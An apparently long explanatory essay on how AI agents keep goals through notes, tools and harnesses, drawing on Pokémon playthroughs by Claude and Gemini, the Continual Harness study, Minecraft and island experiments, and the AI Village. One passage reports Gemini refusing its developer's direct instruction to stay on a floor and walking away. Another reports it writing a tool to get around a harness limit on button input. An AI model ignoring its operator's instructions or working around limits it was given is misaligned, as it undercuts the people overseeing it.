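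Luck played some part. Earlier Claude models often used the move Dig to escape when they were stuck in a cave. In Victory Road this resets the boulder puzzles, so they would have had to start over. Opus 4.7 never had the move. It received the item that teaches Dig when its team was full of Pokémon that could not learn it, and later threw the item away to make room in its bag. One viewer blames Dig for the failure of previous models. Another thinks Dig would only have delayed Opus 4.7, because it could have used its notes to solve the puzzles again. The second view is more plausible, since Opus 4.7 did solve several of them more than once.

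The models had also learned about the game from walkthroughs in their training data. They referred to the order of the plot, the rough location of exits and important items, and even the floor of Silph Co. that holds the key. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 specifically on Pokémon. Another replied that the improvement had been gradual and similar to earlier ones. Walkthroughs cannot account for the whole difference between models, since Opus 4.5 was trained on them too, and the walkthroughs did not seem to help with individual puzzles. But they may well have kept all the Claude models heading to the right places, which makes a Pokémon run a weak test of whether notes alone can preserve a long-term goal.

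### Claude Fable 5 and a test with public logs

A month after Opus 4.7's win, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which finished a Pokémon game with much less help. The June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the model completed Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, from raw screenshots, with no map, navigator or readout of the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools.

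The announcement also describes an experiment on notes in Slay the Spire, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards and fights a series of battles. Letting the models keep files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. This is better evidence about notes than any playthrough, because Anthropic compared play with and without them. But the launch page gives only the ratio of the two gains, so both could have been large or both tiny.

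The Pokémon claim came without a step count, a cost or a number of attempts, so the independent programmer qingze built a similar harness in about 800 lines of code, described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, and published the complete logs. At each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or overwrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the model summarized the recent history, and the harness discarded the rest. Fable 5 played a Chinese translation of FireRed and won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. The single run covered only the first of eight badges.

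The logs show that early on, the agent bumped into a ledge, found a gap, and made a useful note that ledges can be crossed only downward. It kept the note through dozens of summaries and had no more trouble with ledges.

In an earlier run with the same harness, a small model running on a local computer wrongly wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes, then trusted this over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run. The prompt for Fable 5 therefore included a warning that notes are past guesses, and that any note claiming the game has frozen needs a fresh test. Fable 5 did not make this mistake, but it is a far more capable model, so the warning may not be the reason.

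The prompt also told Fable 5 not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, as Hershey had told Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Fable 5 relied on it anyway. At turn 78, it wrote a plan in its notes that included collecting "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city. The game did not mention the parcel until turn 219. The note happened to be correct, unlike Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interpretation of Route 4. But it shows that an agent's notes can contain information it never observed, which a later session cannot tell apart from the rest.

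qingze's *The Brave Wanderer* tested how much Fable 5 depended on such knowledge by giving it a fan-made game released in January 2026, for which its training data contained essentially no walkthrough. The harness and the 2,000-turn limit stayed the same.

| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent human play time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
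| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |
| Summaries of recent history | 100 | 99 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

The agent updated its notes about as often in both games but got only about a third as far in the unfamiliar one. It still pursued its aims sensibly, but it lacked a sense of where things were. After losing to a fellow recruit, it wrote a battle plan in its notes, trained its Pokémon and won the rematch. Some of the gap is due to the games themselves, since the fan-made one opens with a much harder maze. To separate this from the effect of unfamiliarity, qingze plans to rearrange the map of FireRed.

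A trial with Pokémon Crystal, an official game, supports the same conclusion. Fable 5 correctly worked out how ledges function there too and recorded each gap it tried, but in 763 turns it never got across the first road. The game restarted several times during the run, which erased the agent's progress but not its notes, so it failed despite having records of its earlier attempts.

Models can also divide the work. In September 2026, *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reported that Jev had finished the game in under a week. Jev picks from a list of choices and is not a language model. Claude Opus 5 coached it through the dead ends, where the earlier Claude runs had lost most of their time.

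Fable 5 had no such coach in the fan-made game. At turn 456, it stood in front of a building that it recognized as probably a Pokémon Center. It was looking for a warehouse, so it walked on without writing down the building's location, which it had no reason to record at the time. At turn 1,570, a character gave it a task at that Center. It noted where the task was, but could no longer connect the name with the building it had passed. Near the end of the run, it remembered the task but not the way there, and its notes listed an unexplored staircase that might lead to the town.

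## Gemini playing Pokémon with tools it wrote itself

The harness in Gemini Plays Pokémon drew a map for the agent. Fable 5's harness did not record locations for it, so it could not find its way back to the Pokémon Center when it had not recorded the location itself. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at Pokémon Blue, which is nearly the same game as Pokémon Red, on March 28, 2025. The Claude stream had inspired him, but he thought its harness had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools.

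Gemini won Pokémon Blue in May. In August it beat the final opponents of Yellow Legacy, a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow, on hard mode, and in November it finished Pokémon Crystal. Over this period, Zhang removed the specialized helpers he had supplied and gave the model a way to write its own.

### The two runs of Pokémon Blue

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes the first harness in an appendix. The harness translated the game's memory into text because Gemini could make little use of the screen. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, the agent played about as well. The harness also built a text map that filled in as the character explored, and labeled each square with its type and the number of visits. An agent that kept returning to the same corner, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in Mt. Moon, could see from such a map how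 often it had been there.

The model wrote the rest of its memory. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the recent record, and every 1,000 turns the model compressed the existing summaries again. The agent also maintained a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, and lesser ones such as contingency plans. It had no notepad, and in June Zhang's About page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), still described letting Gemini write down important things as a future idea.

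Three sub-agents, all copies of Gemini, assisted the main agent. Guidance Gemini criticized the main agent's play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next, using knowledge of the game from its training. The pathfinder planned routes by working through the map in its reasoning, and in extreme cases found paths of 150 actions. The boulder strategist solved the puzzles in Victory Road. Zhang decided to create these sub-agents, but Gemini wrote most of the instructions for the pathfinder and the boulder strategist.

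Gemini finished Pokémon Blue twice, so sources give two durations. Zhang kept changing the harness during the first run, which ended on May 2 after 813 hours. A fresh run with the finished harness began on May 22 and took 406.5 hours. Viewers counted about 106,500 actions in the first run and 36,801 in the second.

The faster win had other causes besides the finished harness. Google had released a newer version of the model between the runs, and Zhang had added an instruction to play like someone new to the game. The second run took a harder route, through the Seafoam Islands, an optional dungeon that *Gemini 2.5* calls probably the most challenging in the game. Even so, the agent was quicker in places that both runs had to pass. It needed 17 attempts to get the required items from the Safari Zone in the first run and five in the second.

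Progress depended on the model as well as the harness. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same harness, fell behind 2.5 Pro and often failed to find even simple paths.

Gemini 2.5 Pro could stick to a plan for a long time. In a separate run, it lost to the second Gym Leader, who uses Water-type Pokémon. It then spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon whose attacks are strong against Water, and won the rematch. If summaries were as frequent as in the two full runs, it kept to the plan through 20 to 30 of them. The list of goals probably helped, since it kept the plan outside the summaries.

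### False information in the goals

The same list could preserve a mistake. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the remake, FireRed, he wants an item called Tea, which is not in the original. Gemini decided several times that it needed the Tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over.

The error came from training, like Claude's confusion about Route 4, but the agent's memory made it last. *Gemini 2.5* calls this "context poisoning". Misinformation about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summaries, and can take a very long time to undo. If the agent's goal is to find the Tea, it will spend the next 100 turns searching for it, and the summary of those turns will describe that search. Even if the agent then corrects the goal, the summary can reintroduce the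 error.

Guidance Gemini was a poor safeguard because it had the same context and training as the Gemini playing the game. Google's report lists Guidance Gemini as one of the causes of these fixations.

The resulting plans could be absurd, such as the report's example of walking into a house and out again in the hope that a guard would move. Gemini also sometimes let all its Pokémon faint to get out of an area, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done in Mt. Moon, so deliberate blackouts were not unique to Claude or to Hershey's harness.

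For the second run, Zhang told the agent to disregard what it knew about the game's events and item locations. This seems to have prevented several such errors, though it may also have kept the agent from using correct knowledge in a few critical places.

Keeping more of the history in the context window did not solve the problem either. Gemini 2.5 Pro can take in more than a million tokens, but when the context grew well past 100,000, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google's report describes this as anecdotal. If it is right, clearing the history makes the agent lose some facts but also stops it from copying its past actions.

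### Tools instead of helpers

From Yellow Legacy onward, Zhang replaced the ready-made specialists with general tools. The agent could edit a notepad, create a sub-agent by writing its instructions, and write and run code. In a paper Zhang co-wrote, Karten and colleagues report that the agent used these tools in ways nobody had asked for.

In Crystal, for example, Gemini faced a set of switches that open and close shutters under Goldenrod City. It wrote a truth table of the switch combinations in its notepad. Claude Opus 4.5 had no such record in the Cinnabar Mansion. Gemini still spent days on the puzzle because it had skipped a post-battle conversation that contained the missing hint.

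The agent also got around a limit in Zhang's harness, which did not let it enter complicated sequences of buttons. This made renaming a Pokémon slow. Tools that the agent wrote could press buttons, so it wrote one called press_sequence that would enter any sequence it was given.

A saved tool has an advantage over a note because code does not lose details when the agent summarizes its history, but the agent still has to remember to use it. During the Blue runs, when Gemini's Pokémon were low on health, it kept repeating in its reasoning that it had to heal or escape, and for long stretches it forgot to call the pathfinder. *Gemini 2.5* calls this "agent panic", and it happened often enough for viewers to recognize it.

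Gemini kept revising its tools throughout the Yellow Legacy run. Most of the revisions were to a few tools and sub-agents for navigation and battles.

### The Elite Four

At the end of the game, the player must beat the Elite Four, four trainers fought in a row, and then the Champion. After any loss, the player starts again with the first trainer, Lorelei. Karten and colleagues count 18 attempts against Lorelei, 20 against Bruno, 18 against Agatha, 19 against Lance and four against the Champion, with Gemini winning the last. These totals cannot all be exact, because Gemini had to beat Lorelei each time before facing Bruno, so it cannot have faced him more often than her. Gemini probably made about 20 attempts at the whole series and reached the Champion in four of them.

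Between attempts, the agent rewrote the instructions for its battle sub-agent. The researchers extracted 14 structurally different versions, spread over about 22,400 turns. The earliest was a long chain of safety checks, any of which could veto a move. About 800 turns later, the agent produced four versions within twelve turns, pruning or merging the checks each time, and ended with a minimal fallback. It then wrote a compact version, which grew as the agent added rules about the opponent's health, the text on the screen and the opponent's likely next move. Near the end, the agent divided the work between a master agent and five named checks that the master agent consulted.

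Nobody has shown that the later versions of the instructions were better. Karten and colleagues cite the fact that Gemini finished the game, but its Pokémon also gained experience from the battles they won, so the team would have become stronger even with the old instructions. Luck could also explain a win on the fourth try. To find out how much the rewriting helped, someone would have to replay the battles with the same team and an earlier version of the instructions.

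The episode is better evidence of the agent's persistence. The agent pursued the same aim for more than 20,000 turns and kept changing its method when it lost, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to do at the southern wall of Cerulean City. The game made this easier, since a lost battle is a clear sign that something went wrong.

### The Power Plant loop

Gemini got no such clear signal on August 29, 2025, when it spent three and a half hours in a menu. Judging by the turn numbers, it had probably already beaten the Champion by then. It was trying to get to the Power Plant using Fly, a move that takes the player straight to a town they have visited. The player can't fly to the Power Plant, so the plan could not have worked.

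The agent kept overshooting its choice in the Pokémon selection menu, so it deleted the tool it had been using there and wrote a new one, fly_menu_navigator. The agent would give this tool the on-screen text and the name of its destination, and the tool would press the right button.

The agent then wrote itself a lasting note to use the new tool properly and "trust its output". It presented this as a lesson from an earlier mistake, when it had failed to use a newly written tool immediately. The lesson was reasonable, but the agent had not yet checked that the new tool worked.

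The tool never ran because the agent called it incorrectly. To start a tool that presses buttons, the agent had to put the word "tool" in its list of buttons to press. Instead, it reasoned that it needed to scroll down the list of towns and entered "Down". The harness ignored the tool, pressed Down and returned control to the agent. A working tool might have done the same, so the agent recorded that the tool had run and recommended "Down", and it sent the same faulty call 842 times.

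About 800 turns into the loop, the agent did what it called a "mandatory self-assessment". One item covered untested assumptions and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence that fits existing beliefs. The agent wrote that it would cycle through the menu to test whether it could fly to the Power Plant, and added, "I am mindful of confirmation bias." It then planned to call the tool again.

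The self-assessment had some substance, because scrolling through the menu was a way to test that assumption. But the agent questioned only the destination and not the tool, which it had told itself in a note to trust. It also did not decide in advance how many turns the test should take.

The loop ended when the cursor came back to Lavender Town, where the character was standing. The agent realized that it had now seen every destination and that the Power Plant was not among them. After 1,003 turns, it left the menu and walked north to Route 10. (Karten and colleagues place the loop on Route 4, near Cerulean City, but the agent's reasoning and the walk north both fit Lavender Town.)

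The game has only about a dozen destinations, so unless nearly all of the presses failed to move the cursor, it must have cycled through the list many times before. The agent probably could have reached the same conclusion hours earlier. It also escaped without diagnosing the fault, at least in the published reasoning. It stopped using the tool because it no longer needed the menu.

Gemini kept its goal throughout but did not change its method for 1,003 turns, although walking had been possible from the start. It had more ways to change its method than any of the Claude agents on the stream. Karten and colleagues found that the agent created tools mainly in the first 50 to 200 turns after meeting a new obstacle. Once it had been stuck for more than 500 turns, it stopped creating them and repeated actions instead, so its freedom to write tools was least useful in the longest stalls. A context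 full of the same action may have encouraged this repetition, as it did in Pokémon Blue.

### Gemini 3 Pro under the same harness

*Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes a race Zhang ran between the two models in late 2025, giving both the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro and used about 60 percent fewer tokens.

The gap was widest at the Olivine Lighthouse, a tower where the player has to drop through pits in the floor to make progress. Both models at first treated the pits as dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro ruled out the safer possibilities, stepped into a pit, and cleared the tower. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop of bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to win the Fog Badge. That badge comes from a gym in another city and does not require the lighthouse, so the agent could have left and made progress elsewhere.

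Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent, Red, in 17 days, using 1.88 billion tokens. By then Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges and was projected to need 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens in total. “Operation Zombie Phoenix” was Gemini 3 Pro's name for the plan it devised during the seven-hour final battle.

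Gemini 3 Pro was better at noticing that its information was incomplete. In the eighth gym, the data from the game's memory did not show which boulders had fallen into place, and the agent was stuck in a loop until it looked at the screenshot. But it wasted hours on the game's radio because it assumed that left and right changed the station, when up and down did. It still made mistakes in calling its tools, but unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro, it generally noticed and corrected them.

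The shared harness makes this a better comparison than most, but each model had only one run. Commenters pointed out the single runs in a discussion that alphabetting started, also titled *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Some also suspected that Gemini 3 Pro had trained on walkthroughs, or even on accounts of where 2.5 Pro had struggled. Zhang's prompt told both models to rely on what they observed instead of what they remembered. The discussion quotes a passage from his post that gives some evidence that this worked. When he asked the model about the shutter puzzle in a separate chat, it usually gave the right solution, but it did not use that solution during the game.

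That shows the instruction could suppress a specific answer, but the model may still have used other things it knew about Crystal, such as the order of the towns. One commenter suggested editing the game to give the switches a different solution, which would be a stricter test.

OpenAI's models have also finished Pokémon. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 took 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for the earlier o3, and was going to attempt Crystal next. Because the harnesses count steps differently, the gap between GPT-5's total and the 36,801 actions Gemini 2.5 Pro took in its second run of Blue is weak evidence of a difference between the models. The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 is more informative, but it is also based on only one completed game for each model.

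### What Zhang contributed

Some of the continuity in the first Blue run came from Zhang, who remembered earlier sessions when Gemini had forgotten most of what happened from one summary to the next. If he saw the agent make the same mistake for days and changed the prompt, his correction stayed in every later session, as a good note would have.

According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Gemini was so confused in the Team Rocket Hideout that Zhang told it directly to stay on the floor and solve the maze. It refused and left. On April 14 he added the pathfinder, which enabled Gemini to get through. He added the boulder strategist in much the same way, after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road and was making slow progress on the rest.

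A commenter on the same post pointed out that the pathfinder also made it easier to remember a plan. Claude's navigator could reach only squares on the screen, while Gemini's pathfinder could plot a route across half the map. An agent that spends a long time in a maze may forget why it went in, because its context is summarized along the way. A tool that gets it through in two turns avoids those summaries.

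Zhang uses his About page to answer the charge of cheating. He says his changes improved Gemini's general reasoning and never gave it a walkthrough. He names one exception. He told Gemini to talk to a certain character twice to get a key, a requirement he considers a bug in the game. He adds that Claude's harness was refined in similar ways before its stream began. He also asked viewers not to treat the project as a benchmark, and he replied "Better framework, in my opinion" when someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had done so much better than Claude.

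The comparison with Claude is fair, since Hershey also kept changing his harness. But Zhang's distinction between general help and specific hints is less clear than he suggests. Telling the agent to stay on one floor was a specific instruction, even if it had no effect, and the boulder strategist was built for one kind of puzzle.

The second Blue run is stronger evidence that Gemini could win without someone correcting it as it played. Zhang promised to intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, in which case he would fix the problem and restart the run. Gemini won without a restart after May 22. However, it used a harness that Zhang had adapted over 813 hours of watching the same game.

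He did less in Yellow Legacy and Crystal, where the model wrote its own specialists. But he still wrote the general instructions, and the developers fixed recurring failures between runs. Karten and colleagues later gave that repair work to an automated refiner. The agent called the self-assessment in the Power Plant loop mandatory, so it was probably one of those general instructions, but the agent kept pressing Down after following it.

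## Continual Harness: measuring whether agents reuse what they write

Continual Harness automates the repairs that Zhang made by hand during the livestreamed Gemini runs. Karten and colleagues tested it on the early parts of Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald, with several runs of each version, and published the results in May 2026. They also logged when the agents used their stored notes and tools, to measure how often an agent goes back to what it has written, which people watching a stream can only guess.

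### The two loops

In the inner loop, the agent plays the game. It receives a screenshot and a text map of the squares around the character, and presses buttons. It can also write notes and skills and create sub-agents while playing.

After a warm-up, the outer loop runs every *F* steps. The same model, in a role called the Refiner, reads the record of the last *F* steps and looks for problems such as walking in circles, failed tool calls and stalled objectives. It then goes through the harness one part at a time. It rewrites the system prompt, creates sub-agents for recurring tasks, turns successful sequences of actions into skills, and repairs code that has crashed. It also fills gaps in the notes, updates stale ones, and lowers the importance of notes about places the agent has left.

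If *p* is the prompt, *G* the sub-agents, *K* the skills and *M* the memory, then the harness *H* and its update are:

H = (p, G, K, M)

H ← H ⊕ Δ, where Δ = (Δp, ΔG, ΔK, ΔM)

The symbol ⊕ means "apply these edits". The Refiner replaces the whole prompt, but in the other three parts it creates, changes or deletes individual entries. The game does not restart, and the agent takes its next step with the edited harness.

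Hershey's critic mainly compared the notes with each other. The Refiner reads what happened in the game, which gives it a better chance of catching a false note. But it works mainly from the most recent play, and it shares the agent's training and therefore its misconceptions.

### The standard of comparison

The milestones come from the PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 competition for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the common standard that the public playthroughs lacked. Every team played Pokémon Emerald with the same 15 milestones, ending with the first Gym Leader. The game kept running while the model was thinking. Six of 22 teams finished. The winner, a small neural network trained with the help of a language model, took 40 minutes. The fastest team to use a language model during play took 89 minutes,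 compared with 82 for an average human player and 18 for an expert.

General-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code did badly, often because they misjudged their progress. The organizers' harness had a sub-agent to check whether an objective was complete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no such check at Mt. Moon. But the team that needed the fewest steps kept its agent's written memory for only ten turns. That agent relied on a guidebook from its designers, so it didn't need lasting notes of its own on such a short route.

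Continual Harness extends the Emerald route to 31 milestones, adds an 18-milestone route for Red, and measures button presses instead of time. Both routes end at the third gym. Counting the button presses or frames that agents need can reveal differences between agents that all finish. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), three recent models won the first badge in Pokémon Blue, but Grok 4.6 took three times as many frames of game time as Claude Opus 5, which took four times as many as the human record.

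The comparison included a minimal harness, with only the screenshot, text map, buttons and a generic prompt, and an expert harness with hand-built sub-agents, a route-finder, battle calculators and a list of objectives. Continual Harness started with the minimal harness and built the rest during play. In two other versions, the agent inherited the skills, sub-agents and notes of a successful earlier run, and either kept editing them or had to use them unchanged. The researchers tested three sizes of Gemini 3, with at least three runs for each combination of model and harness.

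### What the extra machinery achieved

These are the median results on Emerald:

| Model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% of milestones for $215 | 100% for $130 (from scratch) |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 (inherited, still editing) |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% at similar or higher cost (all versions) |

One milestone is about 3 percent of the route, so the Pro model's gain was almost entirely in lower cost. Continual Harness closed more than half of the gap in button presses between the minimal and expert harnesses on both games. It still lagged in long battles and in gyms with a lot of dialogue.

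The 98 percent is remarkable because the minimal harness had no notes. The Pro agent kept heading for the third gym with only its prompt, the saved state of the game, its recent context and what it knew from training. *The PokeAgent Challenge* had reported that models without a harness made almost no progress in Emerald. The newer model and the text map probably explain much of the difference, and the game now paused while the model was thinking. Whatever the reason, reaching the third gym with notes doesn't show that an agent needed them.

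Flash-Lite did worse with every version of Continual Harness than with the minimal harness. Maintaining notes and tools is extra work, and a model that does it badly may be better off without them.

The researchers also trained a weaker model, the open model Gemma 4, as it played Red. After every 256 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected Gemma's poor moves, and the researchers trained Gemma on the corrections before it continued from the same point. Five runs advanced, while an untrained Gemma never got past its starting milestone. But the published chart shows only runs that advanced, and the weights and the harness changed together, so these runs provide even less evidence about the notes.

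### Most entries go unused

Navigation skills were the clearest success. Agents with Continual Harness called them hundreds of times in 24 hours. In the from-scratch runs, the best tenth of these skills at first gave routes nearly 50 percent longer than the shortest path. The excess fell below 10 percent early in the run, after repairs, and stayed there.

The agents never called most of the skills they wrote. A small set accounted for most of the calls, and even fewer ever worked. Karten and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over the minimal harness to the skill library, but they infer this from the logs and did not run Continual Harness without skills.

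The agents neglected their notes too. Every prompt listed the titles of all stored notes, and the agent could open any of them. The researchers counted a note as used if the agent opened it, cited it in its reasoning or ran a skill stored in it. They looked most closely at two places where notes should help, Mt. Moon in Red and Mauville Gym in Emerald, which has a puzzle with electric barriers. Agents that started from scratch wrote many notes but rarely went back to them, while agents with inherited notes consulted them actively but still left most entries unused. The detailed timelines cover one representative run of each version, so the contrast is only suggestive.

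Continual Harness concludes that notes become useful once the collection is mature and a later run inherits it. A simpler explanation may be that progress in Pokémon is mostly forward, so an agent has already left the places its own notes describe, whereas a run that inherits those notes is about to enter them.

An experiment in Minecraft supports this explanation. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) gave new agents none, part or all of the memory of an agent that had already explored the same world. The new agents had to find and mine iron, diamond or gold. One in twelve succeeded without inherited memory, and eleven in twelve succeeded with all of it. Inherited memory helped only when it included the ore's location. Agents whose inherited memory ended before the explorer had found the ore did no better than agents with none.

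An agent can learn what it needs from a title such as "Route 4 continues east of Mt. Moon" without opening the note, so the Pokémon count probably understates how much the notes helped. Some notes also become useful very late. The ones that led Claude Opus 4.5 back to the Gold Teeth would have counted as useless in a 24-hour test.

### Whether more reuse would help

Agents often fail to notice that a stored skill is relevant. In *Skill-Use* (2026), agents had a library with one suitable skill and up to 29 irrelevant ones. Most models reliably chose the right skill when it was the only one. They did worse with ten skills in the library, mainly because they called no skill at all, and adding more made little difference. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compared two models and found that the stronger one, GPT-5.3-Codex, kept a smaller library and used it more often, while GPT-4o accumulated narrow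 skills it seldom called.

But higher reuse does not always improve results. *SkillAxe* (2026) tested a spreadsheet assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5. The assistant used skills 20 percent of the time when it had a library of 69 that the model had written itself. Merging related skills into a library of 22 raised this to 35.8 percent. The assistant passed 52 percent of its tasks with either library, much more than without one.

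Some stored advice may not be worth reading. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested model-written skills by putting them directly into the prompt, where the agent could not overlook them, and found no significant improvement across 56 data-science tasks. Those skills were general advice for a type of task, though, not lessons from the agent's own failures.

*Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a separate memory agent that decides when to remind the acting agent of stored information. On simulated customer-service tasks, this did better on average than showing the whole memory store at every step or giving a reminder every time. An agent can ignore information in its context window, so a well-timed reminder may be more useful than a longer prompt.

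Reuse was much higher when Karten and colleagues tried a later version of Continual Harness on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games with hidden rules. Saved skills produced 62 percent of the agent's actions. Later levels of a game build on the same rules as earlier ones, so a routine that works once is likely to be useful again. Hermes, another agent running on the same model, used only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls (0.07 percent) to save skills or notes, and it kept rewriting similar scripts from scratch.

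Continual Harness scored 20.5 percent and cost $774, while Hermes scored 8.3 percent and cost $5,674. Hermes completed more levels, 70 against 64, but scored lower because the test rewards using few actions. The stopping rules also favoured Continual Harness on efficiency. The researchers ended a Continual Harness game if a level took more than five times as many actions as a human needed, so its average could not include very slow successes. Hermes could continue for 10,000 actions. Reuse probably made play cheaper, but this comparison does not show that it helped the agent complete more levels.

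In the same version, the researchers had the model give every note a confidence mark from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed). The marks could stop "probably found the key" from turning into "found the key", if the model assigns them sensibly. The researchers did not test the effect of the marks separately, and they acknowledge that misleading evidence can still lead the Refiner to make mistakes.

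### The inherited sub-agents on Red

Agents with an inherited store mostly kept using it, except for its sub-agents on Red. For each call to a skill, sub-agent or note, Karten and colleagues checked whether the entry came from the earlier run. On Emerald, for agents that could keep editing, at least 99.6 percent of calls of each kind went to inherited entries. On Red, the inherited share was 96.5 percent for skills and 100 percent for notes, but only 6.4 percent for sub-agents.

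When an agent on Red called a sub-agent, it nearly always chose one it had just created. The 6.4 percent is the share of calls that went to inherited sub-agents. It doesn't measure how many of those sub-agents survived or how well the agents performed. It is an average over three runs in which the agents made only a handful of sub-agent calls, so a few different choices would have changed it considerably.

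According to the paper's appendix, this switch caused a loss of progress. The inherited sub-agents had been repaired many times, while the new ones were untested and failed more often. From around step 213, the agents used the new sub-agents more than the inherited ones. The agents' progress then fell behind that of agents starting from scratch, and finally behind the minimal harness, according to the appendix.

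The main text contradicts this, citing the same chart but describing the same runs on Red as more efficient than the from-scratch runs at every milestone. The paper therefore documents the switch to new sub-agents well, but does not establish that progress slowed. Even if it did, a handful of poor calls might not be the cause, since the agents could already have been stuck and created new sub-agents in response.

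*Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton thesis on a forerunner of the system, reports that inheriting a harness made early progress up to 20 percent faster, but that agents that could not edit what they had inherited did worse as the game became harder.

### Testing the notes alone

Continual Harness cannot show how much the notes contribute, because the prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory all change together. The agent also benefits from the Refiner's review of its play. Comparing frozen with editable stores tests only whether further editing helps. To measure the notes' contribution, the researchers would have to remove only the notes.

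Su and colleagues removed parts of their Minecraft system one at a time. With the full system, GPT-6 Astra reached 16 of 24 milestones on the way to the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. It reached 9 when it could no longer turn its records into general knowledge, procedures and plans. It did about as badly without its old screenshots (9.7) or without an index for searching its records (9.3). Perhaps the agent needs every part working to get past a difficult stretch after the ninth or tenth milestone. If so, the drops cannot be added up to work out how much each part contributed.

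*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test, in which only the text of the notes changed. The researchers put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task for 30 hours. Every hour the harness cleared each agent's context and reset the island, so only the agent's files carried over. The researchers then set each agent several one-hour tasks. Experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for new ones.

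One agent had written in its notes that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this, the average number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two, the most the original blocks allow. The model, the instructions and the island were the same, so the missing text caused the drop. The agent's scores on three other tasks did not change, so the effect was specific to the erased skill. The researchers tested only three selected agents, with five runs per task.

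Erasing text could also help. A second agent had falsely noted that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Without this note, it built taller towers. A third had correctly noted that a block flies higher if thrown during a jump. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest point. But in another task it got more objects up there, probably because it went back to carrying them. Even a true note can do harm if it leads the agent to use a method where it doesn't work well.

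The prompt supplied the tasks in these tests, so the results show that notes can preserve a skill across sessions, but not that they can preserve a purpose. The 30 hours without a task come closer to showing the latter. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, one agent used its blocks to draw a different figure, such as a butterfly, an anchor or a sailboat. The island kept no trace of the earlier drawings, so the agent began each session by reading its list of finished figures and choosing a new one. The tendency to draw may have come from the model's training, but without the list the agent could not have known which figures it had already made.

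## The AI Village: a group of agents given new goals for more than a year

A Pokémon agent has the same goal throughout its run. In the AI Village, the operators replace the goal every week or so but leave the agents' notes in place. The Village therefore shows both how well agents stick to a goal while it is in force and what they carry over from it after the operators end it.

### The agents, the goals and the staff

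The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming whatever they chose to do. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, started the AI Village on a smaller scale in April 2025, with four agents and one shared goal of raising money for charity. They ran for about two hours a day, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. In the last three months of 2025, ten agents ran for four to five hours a day, and in June 2026 more than fifteen ran for four. By late July the Village was open from nine to five every weekday. Kozobarich, an outside observer, counts 27 agents running eight hours a day in the 2026 account *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

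Each agent has its own Linux computer, an email account, and access to the internet and the group chat. The goals are broad, such as reducing global poverty or running a merchandise store. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* counts 16 goals and 19 models between April and December of that year. While viewers could still help in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 and brought 23 people to a park to hear a story they had written. After the staff closed the chat to viewers in the summer, the agents made $200 from merchandise and gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week.

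The staff announce each goal in the chat, in addition to the reminder in the system prompt. Binksmith estimates in *How the AI Village works* that they also send one to four steering messages a week. They sometimes step in when an agent has badly misread its goal, but they often let it continue to see how far it will go. This makes the Village a good place to see drift, though how long an episode lasts depends partly on when the staff decide to step in.

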